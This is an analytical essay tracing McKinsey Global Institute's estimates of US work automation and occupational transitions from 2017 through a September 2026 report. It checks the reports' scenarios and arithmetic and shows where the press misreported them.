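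The rates also differed less between places than one might expect. Automation could displace more than a quarter of workers in 512 counties, most of them rural, with about 20 million people in total. In cities with many highly educated workers, such as Washington, DC, and Durham, North Carolina, it could displace just over a fifth.

MGI expected the new jobs to be much less evenly spread. It forecast that 25 cities and fast-growing hubs, with the areas around them, would get at least 60 percent of US job growth up to 2030. Many rural counties and struggling cities, with about a quarter of the population, could have little or no net job growth for a decade. A clerk in one of these places would be about as likely to be displaced as a clerk in Washington, but much less likely to find other work nearby.

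The share of Americans who moved to another county or state in a year fell from 6.1 percent in 1990 to 3.6 percent in 2017. If an Ohio county loses 1,000 office support jobs and Austin gains 1,000, the national model shows no net change and leaves out the Ohio workers, who would have to change occupations or leave their county. Because few people relocate, the 2017 count of 16 million may be too low.

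### The 2021 report: the pandemic moves demand

The Covid-19 pandemic then changed where people worked and shopped within a few weeks. In *The future of work after COVID-19*, Lund, Madgavkar and colleagues (2021) estimated which of these changes would last and how they would affect occupations by 2030 in eight countries: China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *Pandemic's Lasting Impact*, a summary by the New Jersey business association NJBIA, the analysis covered 800 occupations, and the eight countries had almost half of the world's population and 62 percent of its GDP.

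Lund and colleagues compared two scenarios for 2030. The first, without the pandemic, included automation and the sources of demand MGI had modeled in 2017, such as rising incomes, aging and infrastructure. The second added the pandemic's effects, which were more remote work, less business travel, and faster growth of e-commerce and automation. With the pandemic, about 17 million US workers, roughly one in ten, would have to change occupation by 2030.

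Lewis Silkin's *The future of work after Covid-19* (2021), a law firm's short notice of the report, gave the increase as up to 25 percent more workers than previously estimated. The 25 percent is the difference between the two scenarios in the 2021 report, not a change from the 2017 report. If it applied in full to the United States, the count without the pandemic would have been just under 14 million. That is below the 16 million of the 2017 midpoint scenario, so MGI must have changed other inputs as well. Comparing 17 million with 16 million would therefore make the effect of the pandemic look much smaller than MGI estimated.

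Most of the increase came from changes in demand. Lund and colleagues estimated that 20 to 25 percent of workers in advanced economies could work from home three to five days a week, four to five times as many workers as before the pandemic. People working from home buy fewer lunches near the office and take fewer trains, which reduces demand for cooks, cashiers and station staff. Lund and colleagues also assumed that about a fifth of business travel would never come back, which would similarly reduce demand for workers in hotels, airports and restaurants.

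E-commerce moves jobs from shops to warehouses and delivery vans. In 2020 its share of retail sales grew two to five times as fast as before the pandemic. Lund and colleagues estimated that these trends together could eliminate 4.3 million US jobs in customer service and food service and add nearly 800,000 in transportation.

The automation part of the increase came from MGI's assumption that employers would install machines sooner, especially where people work close together and could infect one another. MGI did not raise its estimate of what machines could do. Companies had also bought machines to meet sudden increases in orders, for example in warehouses. Lund and colleagues cited a July 2020 survey of 800 executives, two-thirds of whom said they were increasing their investment in automation and AI. This is fairly weak support for a forecast to 2030, because the executives were describing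 their plans during an emergency, and a company that buys a robot a year early because of a pandemic may buy one fewer the year after.

The pandemic trends raised the number of occupational transitions by more than the job losses alone would suggest, because they also reduced demand for jobs that displaced workers could otherwise have moved into. In MGI's earlier scenarios, automation mostly displaced people in factories and offices, while shops, restaurants and hotels kept growing. A displaced data entry clerk could become a shop assistant with little training. In the pandemic scenario, shops and restaurants were shrinking too, and nearly all growth in demand was in high-wage occupations. Lund and colleagues estimated that more than half of displaced low-wage workers might have to move into a higher wage bracket, which usually means learning different skills.

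NJBIA reported that in Europe and the United States, women, members of ethnic minorities and people without a college degree had become more likely to need a new occupation than before the pandemic. In the United States, people without a degree were about 1.3 times as likely to need a new occupation as people with a degree. Many of them worked in shops, kitchens and hotels, where MGI had expected steady growth two years earlier.

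## Generative AI raises the 2030 estimate, 2023 and 2024

From 2017 to 2021, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) revised its forecasts of labor demand but hardly changed its view of what machines could do. It changed that view after the arrival of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, four months later. In June 2023 McKinsey published new global estimates in *The economic potential of generative AI*, and in July MGI applied them to the United States.

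### New dates for human-level language

The researchers kept the 2017 method. Michael Chui, an MGI partner, said in a conversation published by McKinsey that his team covered 850 occupations in 47 countries. Experts again judged when technology would match people in each capability, but their answers had changed.

The most important change was in understanding natural language. In 2017 MGI estimated that machines might understand language as well as the median person in 2027 at the earliest. In June 2023 McKinsey moved that date to 2023. The experts also brought forward the dates when machines might match the median person, and someone in the top quarter, in many other capabilities.

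A four-year change in one capability had a large effect because language was the only capability missing for many office activities to meet MGI's test for automation. A university teacher of English literature, for example, prepares tests and evaluates students' work. Long before 2023, software could store the tests and add up the marks, but it could not read an essay. Once language met MGI's test, such activities became automatable all at once. McKinsey estimated that activities requiring natural language take up 25 percent of all working time.

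As a result, the worldwide technical automation potential rose from about 50 percent of working hours to between 60 and 70 percent. For the United States, Ellingrud and colleagues estimated an 18-point increase, from 44 to 62 percent. The 44 percent is slightly below MGI's January 2017 estimate of 46 percent, so generative AI accounts for the whole increase since then. Better language understanding alone could explain most of the increase, since MGI had earlier estimated that reaching the median level would add 13 points.

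Chui called the 60 to 70 percent a theoretical potential that depends on combining generative AI with other technologies, so it does not measure what ChatGPT could do by itself. The US figure of 62 percent describes technology that already existed in 2023, yet it is the average of an early and a late scenario. The experts evidently disagreed about what machines could already do, as well as about the future.

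### Which kinds of work became easier to automate

The increase varied widely by type of work. The next table shows McKinsey's estimates of the automatable share of each type, with and without generative AI. The last column is the increase multiplied by each type's share of US working time in MGI's 2017 report.

| Type of activity | Without generative AI | With generative AI | Gain (points) | Added to the US total (points) |
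|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying expertise | 24.5% | 58.5% | 34.0 | 4.8 |
| Managing and developing people | 15.5% | 49.0% | 33.5 | 2.3 |
| Dealing with customers and other outsiders | 24.0% | 45.0% | 21.0 | 3.4 |
| Processing data | 73.0% | 90.5% | 17.5 | 2.8 |
| Collecting data | 68.0% | 79.0% | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 45.0% | 46.0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Physical work in predictable settings | 72.5% | 73.0% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

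The last column adds up to about 15 points. This is only a rough check on MGI's 18 points, because it applies rates from a worldwide analysis to American working time. About two-thirds of the total comes from expertise, management and dealing with people, the three types of work that MGI rated hardest to automate in 2017. Physical work adds almost nothing.

In MGI's earlier models, machines mostly took over the work of people with lower-middle incomes, but McKinsey now expected generative AI to increase automation most in well-paid work that requires a degree.

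### Half of the world's work by 2045

McKinsey then reran its adoption scenarios with the new dates. In 2017 MGI had expected machines to be doing half of the world's work by about 2055. In 2023 McKinsey gave the range for its old scenarios as 2035 to 2070, with a midpoint around 2053, and the range for its new ones as 2030 to 2060, with a midpoint of 2045.

McKinsey described this as an acceleration of roughly a decade. The new date is ten years earlier than the 2055 date and eight years earlier than the 2053 one. The "half" also refers to a different set of activities, because the old scenarios covered work done in 2016 and the new ones cover work done in 2023.

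The early and late dates for the technology had moved closer together, which McKinsey took as a sign of greater confidence. The 2017 language forecast is a reason for caution. The experts' earliest date for median-level language understanding was 2027, but by McKinsey's own assessment machines reached that level in 2023. The true date was earlier than the whole range, so a narrower range for the remaining capabilities could be more likely to miss.

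### From 21.5 to 29.5 percent of US hours

Ellingrud and colleagues estimated that 21.5 percent of current US work hours would be automated by 2030 without generative AI and 29.5 percent with it. MGI had used a figure of 23 percent since 2017, so without generative AI its 2030 forecast would have gone down slightly.

Ellingrud and colleagues expected employers to adopt generative AI quickly because the tools are relatively cheap and easy to obtain and connect to existing systems. A law firm can give its staff a chatbot in a few weeks, whereas a factory may need years to plan, buy and install a line of robots.

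Ellingrud and colleagues also reported how much generative AI adds in the late and early scenarios behind this midpoint, so readers can calculate the figures without it.

| Share of US work hours automated by 2030 | Late scenario | Early scenario | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without generative AI | 2.7% | 40.3% | 21.5% |
| Added by generative AI | 1 point | 15 points | 8 points |
| With generative AI | 3.7% | 55.3% | 29.5% |

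The eight-point increase in the headline estimate is the average of a one-point increase in the late scenario and a fifteen-point increase in the early scenario. In the late scenario, generative AI makes almost no difference by 2030, because slow employers cannot install much of it in seven years.

In the early scenario, employers would automate almost nine-tenths as many hours by 2030 as 2023 technology could handle in theory. This is possible, because technology would improve in the meantime and software spreads faster than machinery, but only if all of the scenario's fast assumptions hold at once.

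The late scenario is just as extreme in the other direction, and the headline figure depends on weighting the two equally. Giving the late scenario three times the weight of the early one produces 16.6 percent, and reversing the weights produces 42.4 percent.

Generative AI also widened the gap between the early and late scenarios for 2030, from about 38 points to almost 52. The gap grew even though McKinsey became more confident about dates, because adoption follows an S-shaped curve. By 2030, the early scenario has now entered the steep part of the curve, while the late scenario is still on the part that is almost flat.

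MGI's wording obscured much of this. On the summary page of the July report, MGI wrote that machines could take over "up to 30 percent" of hours, which sounds like a maximum, but the maximum in the model was 55.3 percent.

### Teachers, engineers and lawyers moved most

The eight-point national increase combines large changes in professional work with small ones elsewhere. *A new future of work* (Hazan, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2024) reports the US results for each occupational group as whole percentages. The table shows some of them beside the change in labor demand that Ellingrud and colleagues expected in the same groups.

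| Occupational group | Hours automated by 2030 without generative AI | With generative AI | Gain (points) | Change in labor demand, 2022–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and workforce training | 7% | 24% | 16 | +3% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 14% | 30% | 16 | +23% |
| Creative work and arts management | 10% | 25% | 15 | +11% |
| Business and legal professions | 16% | 30% | 14 | +7% |
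| Office support | 31% | 38% | 7 | −18% |

(The gains do not always match the other columns because of rounding.)

Among individual occupations, lawyers and judges had the largest gain, at 22 points. Lawyers spend much of their time searching earlier cases for precedents and adapting standard documents to a particular client. Generative AI can do the search and draft the documents, which the lawyer then checks and edits. Engineers and teachers gained about 18 points. A civil engineer could use the technology to check a design against all relevant building codes, and a teacher could use it to grade tests.

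The estimate for office support rose only seven percentage points because machines could already do much of that work. Generative AI narrowed the gap between clerks and professionals, but office support still had the highest estimate of these groups, with 38 percent of hours automated by 2030.

### Nearly 12 million workers who may need a new occupation

Ellingrud and colleagues estimated that 11.8 million workers, or 7.5 percent of those employed in 2022, might have to change occupation by 2030. More than 84 percent of them worked in four groups, which were not the groups where generative AI made the most difference.

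| Occupational group | Net change in jobs, 2022–30 | Workers who may have to change occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Office support | −3.7 million | 4.7 million |
| Customer service and sales | −2.0 million | 2.7 million |
| Production work | −0.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Food services | −0.3 million | 1.2 million |
| All other groups | +12.7 million | 1.9 million |

The number of clerks would fall by 1.6 million, retail salespeople by 830,000, administrative assistants by 710,000 and cashiers by 630,000. Much of this work is repetitive or consists of collecting and processing simple data, which software could already handle before generative AI. Shopping was also moving online.

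Production work as a whole would shrink by only about 100,000 jobs, but 1.4 million of its workers may need a new occupation. The overall loss is smaller because demand for some production workers would grow, even as factories needed fewer assemblers, packers and molding machine operators.

About nine million of the 11.8 million would have to leave their occupational group, like a waiter who becomes a delivery driver. The comparable figure from 2017 is MGI's 16 million, which also included only moves between broad categories. Both estimates come to about 1.1 million a year, since the 2017 count covered 14 years and the 2023 count covers eight.

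Ellingrud and colleagues' count of 11.8 million includes people who would lose work for reasons that have little to do with automation, such as online shopping or the decline of high-emission industries. Press reports often left this out. *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says* (Confino, 2023) attributed all 12 million job switches, and the whole 30 percent of hours, to generative AI. MGI estimated that the technology added eight of the 30 percentage points. It did not publish a count of transitions without generative AI, so the technology's effect on the 11.8 million is unknown.

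### Why low-wage workers were up to 14 times likelier to move

Almost 80 percent of the transitions, or 9.4 million, would affect people earning less than $38,200 a year. Ellingrud and colleagues divided workers into five wage groups of about equal size. The next table compares each of the two lowest groups with the highest, whose members earned at least $68,700.

| Annual wage | Likelihood of needing a new occupation, compared with the highest earners |
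|---|---|
| Less than $30,800 | 10 times |
| $30,800 to $38,200 | 14 times |

The lowest-paid workers are somewhat safer from automation than the next pay group up because they cost less to employ. A machine that would pay for itself by replacing a $35,000 clerk may not do so by replacing a $25,000 kitchen helper. Some of the lowest-paid jobs, such as cleaning hotel rooms, also involve physical work in unpredictable places, which is still difficult for robots.

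The ratio of 14 is large partly because hardly any of the highest earners would have to change occupations. In this forecast, most workers in the two lowest-paid groups would stay in their occupation. About 15 percent of them would need a new one, compared with about 2.5 percent of workers in the other three groups combined, a roughly sixfold difference.

CBS News' *Many low-wage service jobs could be eliminated by AI within 7 years* changed MGI's finding when it reported that generative AI was 14 times as likely to eliminate jobs paying under $38,000 as other jobs. MGI's figure compares one wage group with the highest earners only, covers every cause of falling demand, and counts workers who need a new occupation. As an example of the machines that would replace these workers, CBS News gave fast-food kiosks, which do not need generative AI.

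The other differences between workers were much smaller. People without a bachelor's degree were 1.7 times as likely to need a new occupation as people with one. Women were 1.5 times as likely as men, mainly because many of them work in office support and customer service. Black and Hispanic workers were 1.1 times as likely as white workers. MGI derived these ratios from who held each job at the time, so they do not account for discrimination in hiring or for how easily each group finds new work.

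### Adding past and future moves

MGI also compared its new estimate with the 2021 projection of about 17 million transitions by 2030. To do so, it added the moves that had already happened to those it still expected:

8.6 million (2019–22) + 11.8 million (2022–30) = 20.4 million

Ellingrud and colleagues described this total as almost 25 percent higher than the earlier estimate. It is only 20 percent higher than exactly 17 million, so the unrounded 2021 figure was probably closer to 16.5 million.

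The increase is weak evidence of an effect from generative AI, because most of it happened before ChatGPT could have affected anyone's job. Workers made 5.6 million moves from 2016 to 2019, the three years before the pandemic. If they had made the same number from 2019 to 2022, the total would have been 5.6 + 11.8 = 17.4 million, almost exactly what MGI projected in 2021. The increase comes from the unusually large number of moves during the pandemic.

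The two parts of the sum also measure different things. The 8.6 million is an estimate of past moves, based on which occupations lost workers. Many of those workers left by choice. Americans quit 48 million jobs in 2021 and 51 million in 2022, and openings for low-wage work did not fall. Restaurants had fewer waiters partly because they could not hire enough. The 11.8 million is a forecast of how many people would have to leave their occupations because employers no longer needed them. A waiter who quits for a better job and a clerk whose job disappears each add one to the total, but the clerk is likely to need much more help.

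Ellingrud and colleagues wrote that the further moves "may be needed". McKinsey was less cautious when it announced the report, writing that another 12 million shifts "are expected by 2030" (McKinsey, 2023).

### Why the model has no mass job loss

If machines take over 30 percent of work hours, it may seem surprising that only 7.5 percent of workers have to change occupation and that total employment grows. For its productivity estimates, MGI still counted every automated hour as an hour of displaced work, as it had in 2017. With about 165 million jobs in 2030, this gives

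165 million × 29.5% = about 49 million FTEs

before any new demand. The number of transitions is only about a quarter of that, because most of the lost work reappears as new demand in the same occupation.

For example, MGI expected machines to do 30 percent of the hours in STEM occupations, such as software development, by 2030, but it also expected 23 percent more STEM jobs. If every automated hour saves an hour of labor, 70 engineers could do the work that took 100 in 2022. To employ 123, companies would have to want about 76 percent more of this work than in 2022, since 123 / 70 is about 1.76.

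MGI had reasons to expect strong growth. Banks, insurers, drug companies and hospitals were hiring programmers as they moved more of their work onto computers, and demand for software usually rises when it gets cheaper. Still, growth of 76 percent in eight years, or about 7 percent a year, is a lot to expect when technology companies were laying off programmers in 2023. Ellingrud and colleagues acknowledged that generative AI might have larger effects than they had modeled.

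MGI expected health care to add 5.5 million jobs, because the population was aging and machines could do relatively little of the work. It assumed that the number of health workers per person over 65 would stay about the same. It also expected government spending on roads and clean energy to add jobs for builders and electricians. The move to net-zero emissions, for example, would remove 3.5 million jobs and create 4.2 million. McKinsey's *The future of work in America*, a short chart feature with the same title as MGI's 2019 report, also listed sources of demand from the 2017 model, such as rising incomes.

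However, the model could not have produced mass unemployment even if these estimates had been much lower. MGI took its 2030 job total from US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections, which assume full employment, and itself calculated how those jobs would be divided among occupations. If automation had removed more office jobs in the model, those workers would have been counted in other occupations.

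Ellingrud and colleagues wrote that they did not predict total employment and could not rule out job losses, at least in the short term. Confino wrote that generative AI would not lead to mass unemployment, but MGI had largely assumed this, so the forecast is not evidence for his claim. The assumption is reasonable for a forecast over several years, since employment has usually recovered from earlier waves of automation.

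MGI also assumed that displaced workers would find new jobs when it estimated productivity growth. It calculated that generative AI could add 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year to US productivity growth through 2030. The lower figure applies if displaced workers return to work at 2022 levels of productivity, and the higher one if they return at 2030 levels. With all other automation included, productivity could grow by 3 to 4 percent a year, compared with 1.4 percent since 2005. Much of this gain to the economy would disappear if displaced workers stayed unemployed, because they would produce nothing.

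### What the May 2024 report kept and changed

In May 2024 MGI compared the United States with ten European countries. Hazan and colleagues reused the 2023 US estimates, so the main results stayed at 30 percent of hours and 11.8 million transitions by 2030. However, they described these results quite differently.

In 2023 MGI wrote that changes in the labor market were happening faster and on a bigger scale than it had expected. Hazan and colleagues later compared the number of moves per year.

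| Period | US moves per year | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–19 | 1.9 million | 1.2% |
| 2019–22 | 2.9 million | 1.8% |
| 2022–30 (forecast) | 1.5 million | 0.9% |

By this measure, the forecast is for fewer moves per year than before the pandemic. The 2023 report found an increase because it added the 11.8 million moves to those made during the pandemic. The 2024 report divided the same 11.8 million by eight years and found a return to normal. The yearly rate is more useful for judging whether the labor market can cope, although a national figure doesn't show local differences.

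Europe had almost the same number of expected transitions, 12 million, but this was about double its normal rate. Only 0.4 percent of European workers changed occupation each year before the pandemic, a third of the American share. Hazan and colleagues therefore added a slower scenario for Europe, halfway between the late scenario and the midpoint. This scenario reduced expected transitions to 8.5 million.

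MGI did not publish a slower scenario for the United States. The same calculation for the US would give 16.6 percent of hours automated by 2030, a little over half the headline figure. MGI treated Europe differently because European workers had rarely changed occupations so fast. That is a sensible concern about whether workers can switch, but the pace of US automation was still as uncertain as it had been in 2023.

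Hazan and colleagues also described in more detail what might slow adoption. Companies might not find good uses for the technology, or might lack people who understand it. Customers might insist on talking to a person. Shortages of computing power or electricity could raise costs, and they cited an estimate that data centers' electricity use could more than double between 2022 and 2026. The model also left out the effect of falling prices. If automation makes a service cheaper, people may buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and either would change which occupations grow.

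Hazan and colleagues' main new US estimate was that automation would take over 48 percent of current hours by 2035 in the midpoint scenario. That is about 18 points above the 2030 estimate, and the yearly increase is close to the one forecast up to 2030. If that pace continued, half of current US hours would be automated by about 2036, nine years before McKinsey's midpoint estimate for the world. Higher American wages explain at least part of the difference. MGI did not estimate how many US workers would have to change occupation by 2035.

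## The November 2025 report: what existing technology could do

*Agents, robots, and us*, published by the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) in November 2025, was mainly about the present, whereas MGI's 2023 and 2024 reports were mainly about 2030 and 2035. Yee and colleagues estimated that existing technology, including machines that so far work only in a laboratory, could in theory do activities that take up 57 percent of current US work hours. Agents accounted for 44 percentage points of that estimate and robots for 13.

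MGI calls any machine that automates nonphysical work an agent, and any machine that automates physical work a robot. AI researchers usually reserve "agent" for a system that uses a large AI model to carry out several steps on its own. By MGI's definition, a payroll program from the 1990s is also an agent. The 44 percent therefore covers everything that software can do, including what it could do before recent advances in AI.

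### Why agents could do more than robots

Yee and colleagues separated activities that need physical capabilities, such as handling tools, from those that do not. They also estimated how much of each kind of work requires social and emotional skills. The next table rearranges their results. The rows for work without these skills come from subtraction, so they may be off by a point.

| Type of work | Share of US hours | Machines could do | Machines could not do |
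|---|---|---|---|
| Nonphysical, without social or emotional skills | 42% | 36% | 6% |
| Nonphysical, with social or emotional skills | 23% | 8% | 15% |
| Physical, without social or emotional skills | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Physical, with social or emotional skills | 9% | 1% | 8% |
| All work | 100% | 57% | 43% |

The agents' share is so large because nonphysical work takes up about two-thirds of all hours and because software does this work better than robots do physical work. Agents could do roughly 86 percent of nonphysical work that needs no social or emotional skills, such as processing information. Robots could do a little under half of the comparable physical work, because most of it still requires dexterity and awareness of surroundings that machines lack.

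Social and emotional skills make a large difference in both cases. Agents could do only about a third of the nonphysical work that requires these skills. Yee and colleagues gave the examples of a teacher who reads a student's expression and a salesperson who senses that a client is losing interest.

The 57 percent therefore depends heavily on how MGI rated machines' social and emotional skills. If agents could do the remaining 15 points of nonphysical work in the second row, the total would rise to 72 percent. Higher ratings for these skills alone would probably add fewer than 15 points, because some of this work also needs other capabilities that agents lack.

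The rating is debatable because MGI decides which capabilities an activity needs by looking at how people do it now. A tutoring program might detect from wrong answers that a student is lost, without seeing the student's face. If it taught as well as a person, a test that required it to read facial expressions would underestimate what it can do. But many students, patients and customers prefer a person even when a machine gets the same result.

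### Why 57 percent looks lower than the 2023 figure

MGI estimated the US technical automation potential at 62 percent in 2023 and 57 percent in 2025. The estimate fell even though Yee and colleagues described rapid progress in AI between those years. Models had become better at reasoning, could work with images and sound as well as text, and could carry out longer sequences of tasks.

The two figures come from different scenarios. A note under Yee and colleagues' main chart states that the 57 percent is the late scenario of expert estimates, and that the early scenario is 65 percent. The 2023 figure was a midpoint. McKinsey's *Gen AI flips the script?*, a chart of the 2023 US results by level of education, likewise states that it compares midpoint scenarios. The midpoint for 2025 would be

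(57 + 65) / 2 = 61 percent

which is almost the same as in 2023.

As in 2023, the experts disagreed about what machines could already do. The eight percentage points between 57 and 65 percent represent work that existing technology could do only if the more optimistic experts are right.

Readers could easily miss the change of scenario. The introduction gives the 57 percent figure without mentioning the change, and the endnote to that sentence is about unpaid work. A later endnote mentions the late scenario but compares it with an early scenario of 60 to 70 percent for the whole world instead of the 65 percent for the United States.

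MGI kept the late scenario for Europe. In a companion report, Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues (2026) estimated that existing technology could automate 58 percent of work hours in ten European countries, 44 percent through agents and 14 percent through robots. Europe and the United States are therefore similar, at least in MGI's model, but the apparent decline since 2023 is not real.

But the like-for-like estimate did not rise either, which is surprising after two years of fast progress in AI. Yee and colleagues did not explain this. One likely reason is that in 2023 MGI had already rated machines' language understanding as equal to the median person's, so further improvement would make few more activities automatable. Much of the remaining work needs social skills or dexterity, where MGI saw less progress. The chart also shows technology as of 2024, so it leaves out advances made in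 2025.

The figure for robots is even stranger beside MGI's first report, because it is lower, though robots had not become less capable in eight years. In January 2017, MGI estimated that machines could do about 59 percent of physical work, which contributed almost 18 of the 46 percentage points of US automation potential. In 2025, it estimated that robots could do 37 percent of physical work, or 13 points. The late scenario probably explains part of the difference. The 2025 category of physical work is also broader, with 35 percent of work hours instead of 30.

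### How 27 percent of hours becomes $2.9 trillion

Yee and colleagues returned to the midpoint scenario for their 2030 forecast. They expected employers to have automated about 27 percent of current US work hours by then, slightly less than the 2023 estimate of 30 percent (Fortune, 2023). The report's two main percentages therefore come from different scenarios, a late one for what technology can do and a midpoint one for what employers will adopt.

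Slow progress inside companies may explain the lower forecast. Nearly 90 percent of companies had invested in AI, but fewer than 40 percent reported measurable gains. Still, in 2023 the early and late scenarios for 2030 were more than 50 percentage points apart, so a drop of about 2.5 points is too small to mean much.

MGI used the 27 percent to estimate that automation could generate $2.9 trillion of economic value a year by 2030. For each occupation, it calculated

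value = number of full-time equivalents × annual wage × share of hours automated by 2030

and added up the results. If 1,000 bookkeepers earn $50,000 each and machines take over 40 percent of their hours, for instance, the value is $20 million. Dividing the national total by 27 percent gives a US wage bill of nearly $11 trillion, so the $2.9 trillion is simply the wages that employers paid in 2024 for the hours MGI expects machines to take over.

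The results by sector depend at least as much on the size of the payroll as on the technology.

| Sector | Hours automated by 2030 | Value per year | Agents' share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative support and government | 26% | $368 billion | 81% |
| Health care and social assistance | 20% | $351 billion | 77% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 29% | $323 billion | 90% |
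| Education | 25% | $256 billion | 90% |
| Manufacturing | 31% | $250 billion | 68% |
| Hotels and food service | 30% | $166 billion | 57% |
| All sectors | 27% | $2,929 billion | 77% |

Health care has the lowest adoption rate of any sector but the second-highest value, because its total wages are so large. In hotels and restaurants, machines would take over a share of hours 1.5 times as large as in health care, but the value would be less than half as much.

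Yee and colleagues described the $2.9 trillion as resources that automation could release for other uses. They left the effect on GDP out of their analysis, so the figure does not measure extra national income. The calculation also omits the cost of buying and running the machines, and anything new that workers might do with the time saved. The employer of the 1,000 bookkeepers would gain the full $20 million only if it got the software for free and either cut its wage bill by that amount or gave the bookkeepers other work worth as much.

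Yee and colleagues wrote that companies would have to redesign entire workflows to obtain these gains. A bank, for example, would have to rebuild its loan approval process around agents instead of giving its loan officers a chatbot. This is plausible and might explain why so few companies had seen results. But it is a separate claim from the $2.9 trillion estimate, which is based on what the hours cost and doesn't measure how well companies redesign their work.

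The estimate depends most on the speed of adoption. If employers immediately automated everything that current technology can do, the same method would give $6.4 trillion, more than twice as much. For Europe, Johansson and colleagues also published a slower scenario, which lowered the estimated value for 2030 from $1.9 trillion at the midpoint to $1.1 trillion. The US report gives no dollar value for slower adoption.

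MGI also attributed $1.4 trillion of the US total, almost half, to recent advances in generative AI. In its 2023 forecast, generative AI accounted for eight of the 29.5 percentage points of hours automated by 2030, or a little over a quarter. The 2025 share is higher partly because it is based on wages instead of hours, and generative AI mostly affects well-paid work.

### The Skill Change Index

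In its earlier US reports, MGI had used the adoption forecast to estimate how many people would need a new occupation, but Yee and colleagues used it to estimate the effects on skills. They considered whether new jobs would appear for displaced workers to be beyond the scope of their research. For each skill, their main new measure, the Skill Change Index, is the share of time spent using it that machines could take over by 2030.

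The researchers began with about 6,800 skills that employers often ask for in job postings. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to match these skills to the work activities in each occupation, producing about 3.4 million combinations. They wrote 1,000 examples for the model to imitate and spot-checked its answers. Finally, for each skill, they averaged the adoption forecasts of the matching activities, weighted by working time.

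Suppose that people use the skill of invoicing in three activities. They spend 60 hours preparing invoices, 20 hours reminding customers to pay and 20 hours settling disputes, and machines are expected to take over 50, 20 and 5 percent of these hours. The index is

(60 × 50% + 20 × 20% + 20 × 5%) / 100 = 35 percent

The actual results for all skills were as follows.

| | Midpoint scenario | Early scenario |
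|---|---|---|
| A quarter of skills are below | 23% | 43% |
| Half of skills are below | 28% | 51% |
| Three-quarters of skills are below | 33% | 59% |

Digital and information-processing skills score highest, and skills for assisting and caring for people score lowest. But the middle half of all skills fall within a ten-point range in the midpoint scenario, while the median is 23 points higher in the early scenario. How fast employers adopt automation therefore matters more for most workers than which skills they have.

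The narrow range also affects what "highly disrupted" means. Yee and colleagues applied the term to the top quarter of skills, so a quarter of skills would be highly disrupted however fast or slowly technology advanced. They reported that nearly all occupations have at least one such skill. This would be likely even by chance, because the average occupation has 64 skills, and an occupation with only ten skills picked at random would have a 94 percent chance of including one from the top quarter.

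A skill can also have a low index even when machines could technically do most of the work. McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age*, a short explanation of the index, lists a good driving record among the less exposed skills. Yet Yee and colleagues named drivers among the workers whose jobs machines could in theory do almost entirely. The index measures expected adoption by 2030, and replacing trucks and cars takes much longer than installing software.

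Yee and colleagues found that 72 percent of skills are useful both in work that machines could do and in work they could not, and concluded that most human skills will endure. They based this finding on technical potential, not the index. The percentage depends on the cutoff for classing a skill as belonging to machines. According to a note under the chart, MGI did so only if more than 80 percent of the work that uses the skill is automatable, so a skill could count as shared even if machines could do three-quarters of that work. The report's explanation of the method gives a cutoff of 55 percent instead, which would leave far fewer skills in the shared group. MGI probably used the 80 percent cutoff to calculate the 72 percent, because Johansson and colleagues also used it for Europe.

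### From 57 percent of hours to 40 percent of jobs

Many news reports presented these results as figures about jobs. HRreview headlined its article *AI could replace half of jobs, report warns*, but its first lines gave the 57 percent as a share of hours. In *AI Could Automate Up to 50% of US Jobs*, Jungco (2025) wrote that companies could automate up to half of the US workforce, but added that half the workforce would not disappear and later described the 57 percent correctly.

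Other outlets reported 40 percent, which comes from a different part of the report. Yee and colleagues sorted about 800 occupations into seven groups according to how much of the work people, agents and robots could do. Three groups have a high automation potential:

- Occupations in which agents could do most of the work, such as accountants, software developers and lawyers, with 30 percent of the workforce
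- Occupations in which robots could do most of it, such as welders and cooks, with 8 percent
- Occupations that agents and robots could mostly do together, such as bakers and library assistants, with 2 percent

Together, these occupations account for 40 percent of US jobs. This figure, like Frey and Osborne's 47 percent in 2013, counts everyone in each occupation, so it includes all lawyers even though machines could do only part of each lawyer's work. Yee and colleagues wrote that people in these occupations would still have to guide, supervise and check the machines.

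Robotics and Automation News (2025) kept this meaning and wrote that about 40 percent of jobs were in highly automatable categories. The Times' *AI could replace 40% of American jobs, says report* (2025) described these as jobs that AI could replace. Workplace Insight wrote that AI and robots could do 40 percent of jobs if organizations redesigned their work. Furney's HRreview story opened with the claim that AI could replace up to 40 percent of jobs, but its headline gave a different share. MGI's own chart made the confusion easier by describing the largest group as future work "done mostly by agents".

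The Tribune's *AI-powered automation will change work, but people remain indispensable* counted robots twice. It reported that they could take on 13 percent of hours, which would make 70 percent in total, on top of the 57 percent that already includes them.

Lichtenberg (2025) correctly explained that the 57 percent figure refers to tasks, not lost jobs, but the article's headline, *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job*, was too reassuring. Yee and colleagues neither forecast job losses nor ruled them out. They thought employment would probably evolve rather than shrink if past patterns held, but cautioned that AI might not follow them.

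Yee and colleagues' main example of a job that had survived automation was radiology. The number of US radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, even as AI became much better at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while using hundreds of AI models to analyze images. The number of cashiers also grew after the barcode scanner was introduced, but the number of accountants and paralegals may not, because demand for their work may not rise as quickly. Yee and colleagues also cited studies that linked industrial robots to local job losses, and reports that employers had slowed hiring of entry-level programmers and analysts.

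## The September 2026 report: half of US hours and 11 million career changes by 2035

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) published *Workforce in motion* on September 29, 2026. In it, Ramírez and colleagues estimated which US occupations would shrink by 2035, how many people would have to leave them, and how hard it would be for those people to enter growing occupations. The report took up whether new jobs would appear for people whose work machines take over, which MGI had not estimated in its November 2025 report.

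The table shows the main results in the base scenario.

| Result for 2035 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Current work hours that automation takes over | More than half |
| Current work hours that employers no longer need | 21% |
| Displaced work | About 36 million FTEs |
| New demand for labor | About 41 million FTEs |
| Workers who may need a new occupation | 11 million (range 6 to 16 million) |

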